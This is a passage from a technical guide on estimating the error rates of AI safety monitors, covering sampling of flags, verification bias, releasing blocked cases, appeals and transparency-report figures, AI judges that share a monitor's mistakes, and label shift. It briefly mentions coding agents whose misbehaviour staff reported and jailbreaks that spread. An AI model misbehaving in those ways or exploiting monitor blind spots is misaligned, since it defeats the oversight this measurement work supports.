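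How much stratification helps also depends on how reviews are allocated. Webber notes that strata improve an estimate when prevalence differs between them, and that more of the sample should go where prevalence is neither very low nor very high. The standard rule also accounts for band size, making n_s proportional to N_s√(p_s(1 − p_s)), where p_s is the harmful share of the band. If the low band in the table held even ten harmful exchanges, this rule would assign it about two-thirds of the reviews, because it is almost 500 times as large as the top band.

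*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) includes a simulation that compares plain random sampling with taking 60 cases from each of ten score bands. Sampling by band reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, but reduced the spread of the precision estimates only from 0.045 to 0.036.

### Flags from the same accounts

A few accounts often produce a large share of the flags. The interval of 0.048% to 0.052% is still valid if the company drew its 500 flags at random from all 5,800 and wants an estimate only for the period they came from. Every flag had the same chance of selection, whichever account produced it.

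It does matter if the company samples accounts instead. Suppose it picks 50 accounts at random and has reviewers read ten flags from each. Once they have read a chemist's first few flags, the rest add little information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per account and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts from the same account. With ten flags per account and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 500 reviews are worth about 91 independent ones.

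*Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide to testing fingerprint readers and similar devices, likewise says that the number of volunteers matters more than the number of attempts. Ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000. The guide therefore calls the rule of three and the rule of 30 over-optimistic for most biometric tests.

Clustering also matters when the company uses one month's rate to predict the next. If students on a toxicology course caused 2,000 of the 5,000 false flags, the FPR would fall from 0.05% to about 0.03% when the course ended, far outside the interval. The company can allow for this with a form of bootstrap, in which it repeatedly draws whole accounts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on a few heavy users.

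### Verification bias

The company now has 500 reviewed flags and, from the plain random sample, 10,000 reviewed exchanges without a flag. Pooling them to calculate the rates would give misleading results. Of the 10,431 harmless exchanges in the pool, 431 have a flag, for an apparent FPR of 4.1%, more than 80 times the true figure. All 69 harmful exchanges have a flag, for an apparent TPR of 100%. If the reviewers had read only flags, both rates would have come out at 100% for any monitor.

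Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors are more likely to verify a positive test than a negative one. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with an imaginary cancer screening of 500 people. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

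Among people who had a biopsy, the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers and to give a false alarm in 42% of people without cancer. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied people with abnormal scans to everyone with an abnormal scan, and does the same for normal scans. By this estimate, two-thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans and an eighth of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, about 117 people in all. The TPR falls to 57% and the FPR to 9%.

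Another way to make this estimate is to weight each reviewed case by one over its chance of review. In the running example, each reviewed flag counts for 11.6 exchanges and each reviewed exchange without a flag counts for about 999. The 431 false flags then represent 5,000 exchanges and the 10,000 harmless exchanges without a flag represent 9,994,200, so the estimated FPR is 0.05%. The stratified estimate above weighted cases in the same way, with a different weight for each score band.

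According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision needs no correction if only the test result influences which cases get verified, as Begg and Greenes assumed, but it does if other information also influences the choice. Suppose reviewers skip the random sample and read the 2,900 flags that look most alarming to them, which include 700 of the 800 harmful ones. They would find a precision of 24%, and the company would estimate its FPR at 0.044%. It couldn't correct the estimate by weighting, because the other 2,900 flags had no chance of review. An operator should therefore use a random number generator to pick the cases, and log each case's chance of being picked.

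Weighting removes the bias but doesn't make up for the shortage of data. In the screening example, the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans found two cancers, which gave a corrected TPR of 77%. If they had found one cancer, the corrected TPR would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening of 5,000 people in which about a tenth had a biopsy. The true AUROC was 0.75, but five corrected estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. These intervals came from a bootstrap, which doesn't work when the data contain no missed cases, because no resample will contain any either.

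A second classifier can reduce the sampling error if it labels every case, including those that nobody reviews. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive estimates of this kind for the TPR, FPR and AUROC. They start from the reviewers' estimate and add

ω × (classifier's estimate on all cases − classifier's estimate on the reviewed cases),

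where ω is larger the better the classifier's labels track the reviewers'. Suppose that an AI judge labels 16% of the 500 reviewed flags as harmful but 17.2% of all 5,800. The sample probably contains slightly too little harm, so with ω = 1 the company would raise its precision estimate from 13.8% to 15%. The FPR estimate would fall to 0.049%. Zou and colleagues prove that, with the right ω and a large sample, the result is never less precise than the reviewers' estimate alone.

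### Cases that the monitor blocked

When a payments company blocks a purchase, it doesn't find out whether the purchase was fraudulent, because there is no charge for a cardholder to dispute. A monitor that cuts off a model's reply creates a milder form of this problem. Reviewers can still read the request, but they can't tell whether the model would have given dangerous help or refused.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes how the payments company Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waits to see which are fraudulent. In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block 100,000. Stripe lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so about 80,000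 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and precision is 80%. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold, so recall is 89%. About 20,000 of the 910,000 legitimate payments scored above the threshold, which gives a false-positive rate of 2.2%.

Letting through a flat 5% of the payments above the blocking threshold loses money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends letting through many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top score, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. Stripe logs each payment's chance of getting through and weights each payment it lets through by one over that chance. It can use the same data to estimate how a different threshold or a new model would have performed.

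The estimate becomes less stable as the chance of letting a payment through gets smaller. Stripe calculated precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and at first the figures fluctuated. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of getting through counts as 10,000 payments, so the estimate shifted whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Manapat also warns that repeated attempts are not independent, since a fraudster whose card fails will try it again. He suggests allowing or blocking a whole checkout session together. The operator of an AI monitor has another reason to make the choice once per user. If each retry had a separate 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

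Letting blocked cases through provides information but allows some harm. In payments the harm is financial, and Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month. In the running example, letting through 5% of the blocked exchanges would release 290, about 40 of them harmful. A company might accept that for a spam monitor, but it should not for a weapons monitor, because a better estimate of the FPR is not worth 40 dangerous answers and the people at risk have not agreed to the experiment. Letting cases through at random is defensible only where the operator can cap the total damage and compensate whoever suffers it.

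Unlike payments companies, AI companies can let the model finish a blocked reply and store it without showing it to the user, so that reviewers can judge the complete exchange. The reviewers still won't see what the user would have asked next, which matters if the harm would have emerged over several exchanges.

### Labels that arrive late

Even when a payment goes through, its label may take months to arrive. Manapat explains that a cardholder might take a week or two months to notice a fraudulent charge, so Stripe ignores the most recent 60 days of payments when training and testing a model. In his example, when a model goes live at the end of December, its latest test results are from October.

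An operator that doesn't wait for investigations to finish will usually count too many false positives, because it treats cases as harmless until someone establishes that they are harmful. Suppose that half of the 69 harmful cases among the 500 reviewed flags come to light only after a long investigation. The operator would initially count only 35 harmful flags, so it would estimate precision at 7% instead of 13.8% and the FPR at 0.054% instead of 0.05%.

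If the company knows from earlier months that half of such labels arrive within 30 days, it can double the 30-day count. This correction fails if investigations speed up or slow down. Waiting until nearly all the labels have arrived is safer, but by then the estimate describes old traffic and perhaps an old version of the monitor.

Review queues cause a similar delay. Reviewers tend to finish the easy cases first, so the completed part of a random sample is not itself random. The company can still include the pending cases by counting them first as all harmless and then as all harmful. If reviewers have finished 450 of the 500 flags and found 50 harmful, precision in the full sample must be between 10% and 20%, and the estimated FPR between 0.046% and 0.052%. For many purposes, that is close enough without waiting for the last 50 reviews.

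## Using imperfect labels: appeals, user reports and AI judges

Trained reviewers are accurate but slow, so companies also use cheaper labels. Users appeal against bans and report bad answers, security analysts close alerts with a verdict, and language models can judge millions of exchanges. These proxy labels stand in for the ground-truth label but are less reliable. A proxy label can be wrong, and it may exist only for an unrepresentative set of cases. This selection problem is often worse, because collecting more labels of the same kind does not fix it.

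### Appeals

Suppose users in the running example can contest a flag. They appeal 5% of the flags on the 5,000 harmless exchanges and 2% of those on the 800 harmful ones. Staff grant all 250 appeals over harmless exchanges and reject the other 16. The company could report that 94% of appeals succeed or that it reverses 4.3% of flags, but 86% of flags are wrong. If it treated every uncontested flag as correct, it would estimate the monitor's FPR at 0.0025%, a twentieth of the true figure.

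Anthropic publishes counts of this kind for banned accounts. The latest are in the July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
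| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

The older rows come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeal and reversal figures for late 2025 are as quoted in a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

None of these percentages is an FPR. An FPR divides by all harmless accounts, including the great majority that Anthropic never banned. Reversals per 100 bans could at best show the share of bans that were wrong, and even that requires knowing who appeals. If staff never grant an undeserved appeal, then

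reversals / bans = w × a × g,

where w is the share of bans that were wrong, a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and g is the share of their appeals that staff grant. For early 2026 the left side is 0.37%. If a fifth of wrongly banned users appealed and staff granted 80% of those appeals, 2.3% of bans were wrong. If only 5% appealed and staff granted half, it was 15%. With an imaginary 100 million harmless accounts, the FPR would be 0.26% in the first case and 1.7% in the second.

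Many bans also have nothing to do with a monitor. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated usage policy violations among the reasons for a ban, along with creating an account in an unsupported country and breaching the terms of service. Reversing a ban that was based on a user's location is not evidence about the accuracy of a classifier for weapons questions. When a ban is for repeated violations, one false flag would not normally be enough to cause it, so the error rate for bans can be much lower than for flags.

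Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose 25-fold. The faster rise in reversals could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or that its staff became better at recognising mistakes.

Appeals to an outside body have the same selection problem in a stronger form. The Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin settles disputes between users and social media platforms. According to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the centre made more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It could examine the disputed content in just under 3,000 cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,000 or so, the platform did not hand over the content, and the user won by default.

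The platforms therefore lost about 88% of all decisions, mostly without anyone judging the content. The 59% is a better measure of disagreement, but it mixes posts that platforms wrongly removed with posts they wrongly left up. For removed posts alone, the figure was 52%. For suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible complaints, and users won about a third of the cases the centre could examine. The 52%, like the other figures, covers only people who took their dispute to the centre, and they presumably had better cases than most.

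### Reports from users, analysts and staff

User reports can point to harm that a monitor missed, but some are mistaken. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, some reported content broke no rule, and some broke a different rule from the one the user selected. OpenAI publishes its counts by the category the user selected, so they measure allegations rather than confirmed violations.

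Unreported content is also a poor proxy for harmless content. The victim of an abusive post on a social network may well report it, but in a private conversation with an AI model, the only person who sees a dangerous answer is often the one who asked for it. A company that relied on user reports to count missed harm would undercount it and overestimate its TPR.

Security analysts record a verdict, or disposition, when they close an alert. Analysts with a long queue may close unclear alerts as false positives, which makes the FPR look too high. If they can see the monitor's score, they may defer to it, which makes the FPR look too low. Hiding the score and mixing some unflagged cases into the queue reduces this deference. The unflagged cases also show how often analysts find harm that the monitor did not flag.

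Dispositions can also use a different definition of a mistake. Many security teams have a separate category for accurate alerts about permitted activity, such as an authorised test attack. Suppose reviewers had counted 50 of the 500 reviewed flags in the running example as harmless, but analysts put them in this category. Counting those 50 as correct would raise precision from 13.8% to 23.8% and lower the estimated FPR from 0.05% to 0.044%, with no change to the monitor.

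Employees who use a system may report its misbehaviour, as OpenAI's staff did with the company's coding agents. Comparing a monitor's flags with these reports overestimates the monitor's true-positive rate if both the employees and the monitor are better at catching conspicuous cases.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template that includes accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right), precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first set of these reports, which cover the second half of 2025.

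The template does not ask for an FPR, but anyone can calculate one if the three figures describe the same set of posts. Let A be accuracy, P precision and R recall. For each post in the set that breaks the rules, the system makes on average 1 − R misses and R(1 − P)/P false positives. The share of posts that break the rules is therefore

π = (1 − A) / [1 − R + R(1 − P)/P],

and the false-positive rate is

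FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × R(1 − P)/P.

The last two columns below apply these formulas to the platforms' own figures.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking rules | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% | under 0.03% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% | under 0.05% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% | about 0.1% |
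| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% | about 11% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% | about 60% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% | about 0.6% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% | about 0.0003% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% | about 6% |

If 96% of the posts in TikTok's set broke the rules, the set can't be a sample of ordinary uploads. It probably consists of posts that TikTok already suspected, so the implied FPR of 60% doesn't mean that TikTok removes 60% of all harmless videos. The Facebook and YouTube figures, however, imply a prevalence that is plausible for ordinary posts. The implied FPRs differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and much of that difference must come from the choice of posts.

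Snapchat reported a precision of 94%, a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 84%. These figures cannot all describe one set of posts, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged over countries or taken the figures from separate tests.

YouTube's figures also show that accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. Its system for user content found only 0.15% of violations, yet its accuracy was 98.9%, the same as that of a system that flagged nothing.

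TikTok also appears to calculate recall as a share of the violations it found, leaving out those that nobody found. Recall calculated this way can be high even on a platform that misses most harm. The recall figure in the template is 93.8%, and Social Media Today, a news site, reports TikTok's claim that its automated systems dealt with exactly that share of all violating content without human review in the same half-year. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today gives a similar automated share, 94.1% of about 104 million removals.

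The same news site quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". This is the precision figure, and it can be high even when there are millions of mistakes. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok's report listed 259 million actions taken on the company's own initiative, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions listed only 169 million. If all of these actions were automated and 2.4% were wrong, TikTok would have made about six million mistakes by the first count and about four million by the second.

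The law also requires the indicators to be broken down by official EU language, since a classifier that works in English may do badly in Maltese. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country instead, X covered only seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### An AI judge and the Rogan–Gladen correction

An AI judge is a language model that applies the written policy to each case, and it has its own error rates. To distinguish these from the monitor's, we describe the judge by its sensitivity (Se), which is its TPR, and its specificity (Sp), which is the share of harmless cases it labels harmless, or one minus its FPR.

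By the same identity as for a monitor's flag rate, the share of cases that the judge calls harmful is

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose the company in the running example runs a judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity on all 10 million exchanges. The judge would label about 1% of them harmful, a hundred times the true rate of 0.01%, because it mislabels 1% of the harmless exchanges. If the company treated these labels as the truth, it would estimate the monitor's TPR at 0.8% instead of 80%, because nearly all the "harmful" exchanges that the monitor seemed to miss would be the judge's mistakes.

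The FPR estimate would still be nearly right, at 0.0504%, because the judge removes only about 1% of the harmless exchanges from the denominator and makes few mistakes on the flagged exchanges. The same imperfect labels can therefore be adequate for estimating the FPR but useless for estimating the TPR.

With the exact specificity of 99%, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true prevalence, since (0.010094 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.94 is 0.01%. But the company won't know the specificity that precisely. An estimate of 99.1% would give a corrected prevalence of 0.12%, and an estimate of 98.9% would give a negative one. To estimate prevalence to within half its value, the company would have to measure the judge's specificity on about 15 million harmless exchanges, which is more than its entire traffic.

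The judge is much more useful on the 5,800 flagged exchanges, where harm is common. It labels 760 of the 800 harmful exchanges and 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones as harmful, which gives an estimated precision of 14.0% before correction, compared with a true precision of 13.8%. An error of one percentage point in the judge's assumed specificity would change the corrected estimate by only about one point.

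### When the judge shares the monitor's mistakes

The judge's specificity is probably lower on flagged exchanges than on ordinary traffic, although that calculation assumed it was the same on both. A harmless exchange that the monitor wrongly flagged is likely to be a difficult one, such as a historian's question about how an army made nerve gas, and the judge may misclassify it too.

The risk is greater if the classifier and the judge are similar models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or fine-tuning. If a company used an unmodified version of the same model to judge such a classifier, the two would share much of their training data.

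If the judge's specificity on flagged exchanges is only 80%, it would label 1,760 of the 5,800 as harmful, including 1,000 that are harmless. The company would then report a precision of 30% instead of 14% and an FPR of 0.04% instead of 0.05%. When the judge and the monitor make the same mistakes, the judge confirms some of the monitor's false flags, which makes the monitor look better than it is.

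A test on ordinary traffic would not reveal this. The judge makes about 100,000 mistakes on harmless exchanges across all traffic, and only 1,000 of them are on flagged exchanges, so its overall specificity is 99%. Using that figure in the Rogan–Gladen correction would make the estimate slightly worse, raising precision to 31%. Using the judge's 80% specificity on flagged exchanges gives 13.8%. The company therefore has to measure the judge's error rates on flagged exchanges.

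The estimated TPR will also be too high if the judge misses some of the same harm as the monitor. Suppose the monitor missed 200 harmful exchanges and the judge labelled only half of them harmful. If reviewers read all the unflagged exchanges that the judge labelled harmful, but no other unflagged exchanges, they would find only 100 misses, and the company would estimate a TPR of 89% instead of 80%.

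### Several imperfect labellers

Reviewers also make mistakes, and sometimes no available label is reliable enough to treat as the truth. Latent-class models estimate the error rates of several labellers from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. The true label is the latent class, an unobserved variable that the model infers.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect tests are enough if they are applied to two groups with different prevalence. In each group, the two tests' results can combine in four ways, and because the shares of the four combinations add up to one, they provide three independent numbers. The two groups together provide six numbers for six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences), so the equations can have a solution.

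The solution is correct only if each test has the same error rates in both groups and the tests' errors are independent among items with the same true label. A company could treat its monitor and an AI judge as the two tests, and its chat users and business customers as the two groups. But a monitor for weapons questions will falsely flag chemists more often than novelists, so its FPR would differ between most groups a company could choose.

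With three or more labellers, a single group is enough. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, designed for doctors who disagree about the same patients. A simple version starts with the majority verdict on each case and estimates how often each labeller departs from it. It then recalculates the probability that each case is harmful, giving more weight to the labellers that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

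The labellers' errors must be independent here too. Suppose the true precision is 13.8% and three labellers judge all 5,800 flags. Two are AI judges built on the same model. They always give the same verdict as each other, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The third is a human contractor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, whose errors are independent of the AI judges' errors.

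The model that best fits the three labellers' verdicts has two perfect judges and an error-prone contractor. The method assumes that labellers make errors independently, so two judges who made errors would sometimes disagree. Because these two never do, the method estimates their error rates at zero. It puts the monitor's precision at 30% and the contractor's sensitivity at 42%, even though the contractor is the most accurate of the three. The model fits the verdicts exactly, so no amount of further data from these labellers would reveal the mistake.

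Adding more judges from the same model family makes the problem of correlated errors worse, because they outvote the other labellers. Statisticians have extended latent-class models to allow for such errors, but estimating the correlations takes more labellers, more groups or outside knowledge. Collecting a few hundred trustworthy labels is usually a better use of effort.

### Prediction-powered inference

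Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It combines many proxy labels with a small number of trustworthy ones. The company can apply it to the judge with 80% specificity as follows.

1. The judge labels all 5,800 flagged exchanges and calls 1,760 of them harmful, or 30.3%.
2. Reviewers read a random 500 of these exchanges and find 69 harmful ones, or 13.8%. Among the same 500, the judge called 150 harmful, or 30.0%.
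3. On these 500, the judge's figure is 16.2 percentage points too high.
4. The company subtracts this bias from the judge's figure for all flags and gets a precision of 14.1%.

The FPR is then 0.058% × 0.859, or 0.05%. The company didn't have to assume that the judge's errors were independent of the monitor's, because the reviewers measured the judge's bias directly on the flagged exchanges.

Adding the difference between the judge's two figures, 0.3 points, to the reviewers' 13.8% gives the same answer. Zou and colleagues multiply that difference by a weight ω, as described earlier for a more accurate judge. The calculation above used ω = 1, which is too high for a judge this noisy and makes the variance about 25% larger than if the company had ignored the judge. The best weight here is about 0.42, which gives a precision of 13.9% and a variance 29% smaller than without the judge. Zou and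 colleagues make the same criticism of a 2024 estimator by Zrnic and Candès, which has no adjustable weight and can therefore have a higher variance than an estimate from the reviewers' labels alone.

With the best weight, the share of the variance that the method removes is

ρ² / (1 + λ),

where λ is the number of reviewed cases divided by the number of unreviewed ones. For precision, ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers'. It is 0.56 for the judge with 80% specificity, so 500 reviews are worth about 700. For a judge with 99% specificity on flagged exchanges, ρ is 0.94 and the 500 reviews are worth about 2,500. When a judge shares the monitor's mistakes, prediction-powered inference loses some of its benefit but remains approximately unbiased, whereas the judge's own figure would be wrong by a factor of two.

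Developers of AI products use the same approach to correct evaluations by AI judges. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates a judge that looks for made-up facts in a chatbot's answers and overstates their frequency by ten percentage points. Each week the judge labels 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. The correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones is 0.7, so by the formula above, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 33 human labels without the judge. The tutorial also tracks the corrected rate from week to week, which needs further statistical care.

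### Estimating the TPR and FPR with proxy labels

Precision is a simple average over flagged cases, but the TPR and FPR are ratios in which the label also determines the denominator. Earlier versions of prediction-powered inference did not directly cover them. Zou and colleagues calculate the FPR in three ways, once from the reviewers' labels and twice from the proxy's. With a proxy label f between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), the proxy version is

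FPR_proxy = Σ flag × (1 − f) / Σ (1 − f),

where "flag" is 1 for flagged cases and 0 for others. The final estimate is

FPR = FPR_reviewers + ω × (FPR_proxy on all cases − FPR_proxy on reviewed cases).

Replacing 1 − f with f gives the corresponding formula for the TPR. Reviewers don't have to read a random sample, as long as every case had some chance of review and the company weights the reviewed cases to account for differences in that chance.

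Zou and colleagues tested the estimators in simulations, each repeated 2,500 times, with 1,000 labelled cases, between 1,250 and 100,000 unlabelled cases, and five proxies. The standard errors were never larger than those from the labelled cases alone, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. A proxy equal to the exact probability of each label gave the largest improvement, and a machine learning model trained on all the relevant variables did almost as well. Improvements were larger with more unlabelled cases per labelled case.

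Even random numbers improved the estimates of the TPR and FPR, although they did not improve those of the average label or the AUROC. For the FPR, this is because FPR_proxy is just the flag rate when f is unrelated to the true label. The adjustment then compares the flag rate in the reviewed sample with the flag rate in all traffic and corrects for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few flags. Where the flag rate is close to the FPR, as in the running example, counting flags gives the company most of the information it needs to estimate the FPR.

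In a test on real data, Zou and colleagues used the density of a wine to guess whether it was red. They kept the labels for between a fifth and a third of the wines and used a model of the wines' chemistry as the proxy.

| | Labelled wines only | With proxy labels | If all wines had labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 9.7% ± 1.1 | 11.0% ± 0.5 | 11.1% ± 0.5 |
| TPR | 21.4% ± 2.6 | 20.4% ± 1.2 | 20.2% ± 1.2 |

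The figures after the ± signs are standard errors in percentage points. Without the proxy, halving them would have taken about four times as many labels. The conditions were favourable because the proxy distinguished red from white wine almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996) and about a quarter of the wines were red. An AI judge will rarely be that good on difficult policy questions, and harmful exchanges make up far less than a quarter of all exchanges.

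The TPR estimate suffers most from the rarity of harm. In the running example, reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful. The judge with 99% specificity would label about 100 of them harmful, give or take ten by chance. Scaled up to all unflagged traffic, an error of ten exchanges becomes an error of 10,000, while the true number of misses is 200. A better ω keeps this noise out of the estimate, but the judge's labels then contribute almost nothing. For the prevalence of harm in all traffic, ρ² is below 0.01, so even unlimited judge labels would remove less than 1% of the variance.

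The mathematical guarantees also hold only for large samples, which for the TPR means many harmful cases. The judge can still help reviewers find missed harm. About one in 500 of the unflagged exchanges it labels harmful actually is harmful, compared with one in 50,000 of all unflagged exchanges, so reviewers who start with those it labels harmful find missed harm about a hundred times faster.

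## Estimating error rates without new labels

Last month the company's reviewers found that its monitor had an FPR of 0.05% and a TPR of 80%. This month the flag rate doubled, from 0.058% to 0.116%. The company has its old labelled exchanges and 10 million new ones that nobody has reviewed. Several methods can estimate prevalence or the FPR from these data, but each assumes that a different property of the traffic has stayed the same, so their estimates can differ widely.

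The old labels may also be an unfair test if the company trained the monitor on the same exchanges, because the monitor may have memorised the right answers. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies evaluators who see only a model's outputs on a test set that the model may have trained on. He proves that they can estimate its error rates only if a small number of distinct cases make up most of the traffic. That might be true of a transit agency's chatbot, since many users ask what a monthly pass costs, but probably not of a weapons monitor.

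### If only prevalence changed

Under prior probability shift, which machine learning researchers usually call label shift, the TPR and FPR keep their old values. The identity for the flag rate then has only one unknown:

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to the monitor instead of the judge. For the new month, it gives a prevalence of (0.116% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or 0.083%, about eight times the old prevalence. About 6,600 of the 11,600 flags would be correct, and precision would have risen from 14% to 57%.

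The company knows its TPR much less well than its FPR. If the TPR were 40%, the estimated prevalence would double to 0.165%. Precision would stay at 57%, because about 5,000 of the flags would still come from harmless exchanges.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the formula to any number of classes. They cross-tabulate predictions and true labels on old data, count the predictions on new data, and solve for how much more common each class has become. With two classes there are two equations:

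0.008% × w₁ + 0.050% × w₀ = 0.116% (flagged)

0.002% × w₁ + 99.940% × w₀ = 99.884% (not flagged)

The coefficients are last month's shares of traffic, and the right-hand sides are this month's. The solution is w₁ = 8.25 for harmful exchanges and w₀ = 0.999 for harmless ones. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its predictions distinguish the classes to some extent. With two classes, this only requires the TPR to differ from the FPR. The old data must also contain examples of every class that occurs in the new data.

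The estimate is less reliable when a class is rare. Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on its squared error that grows with the inverse square of the rarest class's share, even for a perfect classifier. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that is a factor of 100 million. The bound is a worst case, but a small error in the FPR can make the estimated prevalence negative, as a small error in the AI judge's specificity did. Replacing negative values with zero, the usual remedy, doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

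*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a method that uses the classifier's scores instead of its flags. Each score has to be a probability that the case is harmful.

1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Adjust every new case's probability to the current estimate, multiplying its odds of being harmful by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones.
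3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all new cases, and take this average as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the monitor gives every flagged exchange a score of 13.8% and every other exchange a score of 0.002%, which are last month's true shares. The estimate rises from 0.01% to 0.018%, 0.030% and 0.043%, and eventually settles at 0.083%, the same answer as the formula. A full range of scores gives the method more information than a count of flags.

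Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then changed the proportions in the test data. Their method's estimates were closer to the truth than the cross-tabulation's at every proportion they tried, but both methods erred towards the 50% share in the training data. When the true share was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% and the cross-tabulation 18.1%. These shares are about a thousand times the prevalence in the running example.

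The iterative method needs calibrated scores, meaning that a tenth of the cases with a score of 10% are harmful. Modern neural networks' scores are often poorly calibrated. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, first recalibrated the scores on held-out labelled data. When the calibration also corrected the average score for each class, the iterative method generally beat the cross-tabulation methods on images of digits, everyday objects and retinas. Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the iterations lead to the best-fitting prevalence, whereas Saerens and colleagues had worried that the method might stop at a local optimum.

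*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes the two approaches as the state of the art for adjusting an existing classifier, and cites a result that weaker forms of calibration are not enough for the iterative one. The company would struggle to show stronger calibration because its reviewers found no harmful exchanges in their random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones, so they can't tell whether a score of 0.002% should have been 0.02%.

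Label shift is easiest to defend in medicine. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then 5% in January. An outbreak changes how many patients have pneumonia but not how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. The true share of X-rays showing pneumonia could be well above 5%. If the detector caught only half of all cases, and 0.1% of X-rays showed pneumonia before the outbreak, the formula would give a January rate of 9.9%.

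Misuse of an AI model is a harder case. If harm rose eightfold because a jailbreak spread on a forum, most of the new harmful exchanges would contain that jailbreak, and the monitor might catch far more or far fewer than 80% of them. The estimated prevalence would be wrong, but the estimated precision would still be right because it only requires the FPR to stay the same.

The iterative method tolerates a little more change. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), it also finds the true prevalence when the distributions of harmful and harmless cases both change, as long as the ratio of their densities at each input stays the same.

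### If only the mix of inputs changed

Under covariate shift, each kind of exchange is still as likely to be harmful as before, so the company can reuse its old labels by giving each labelled exchange x a weight:

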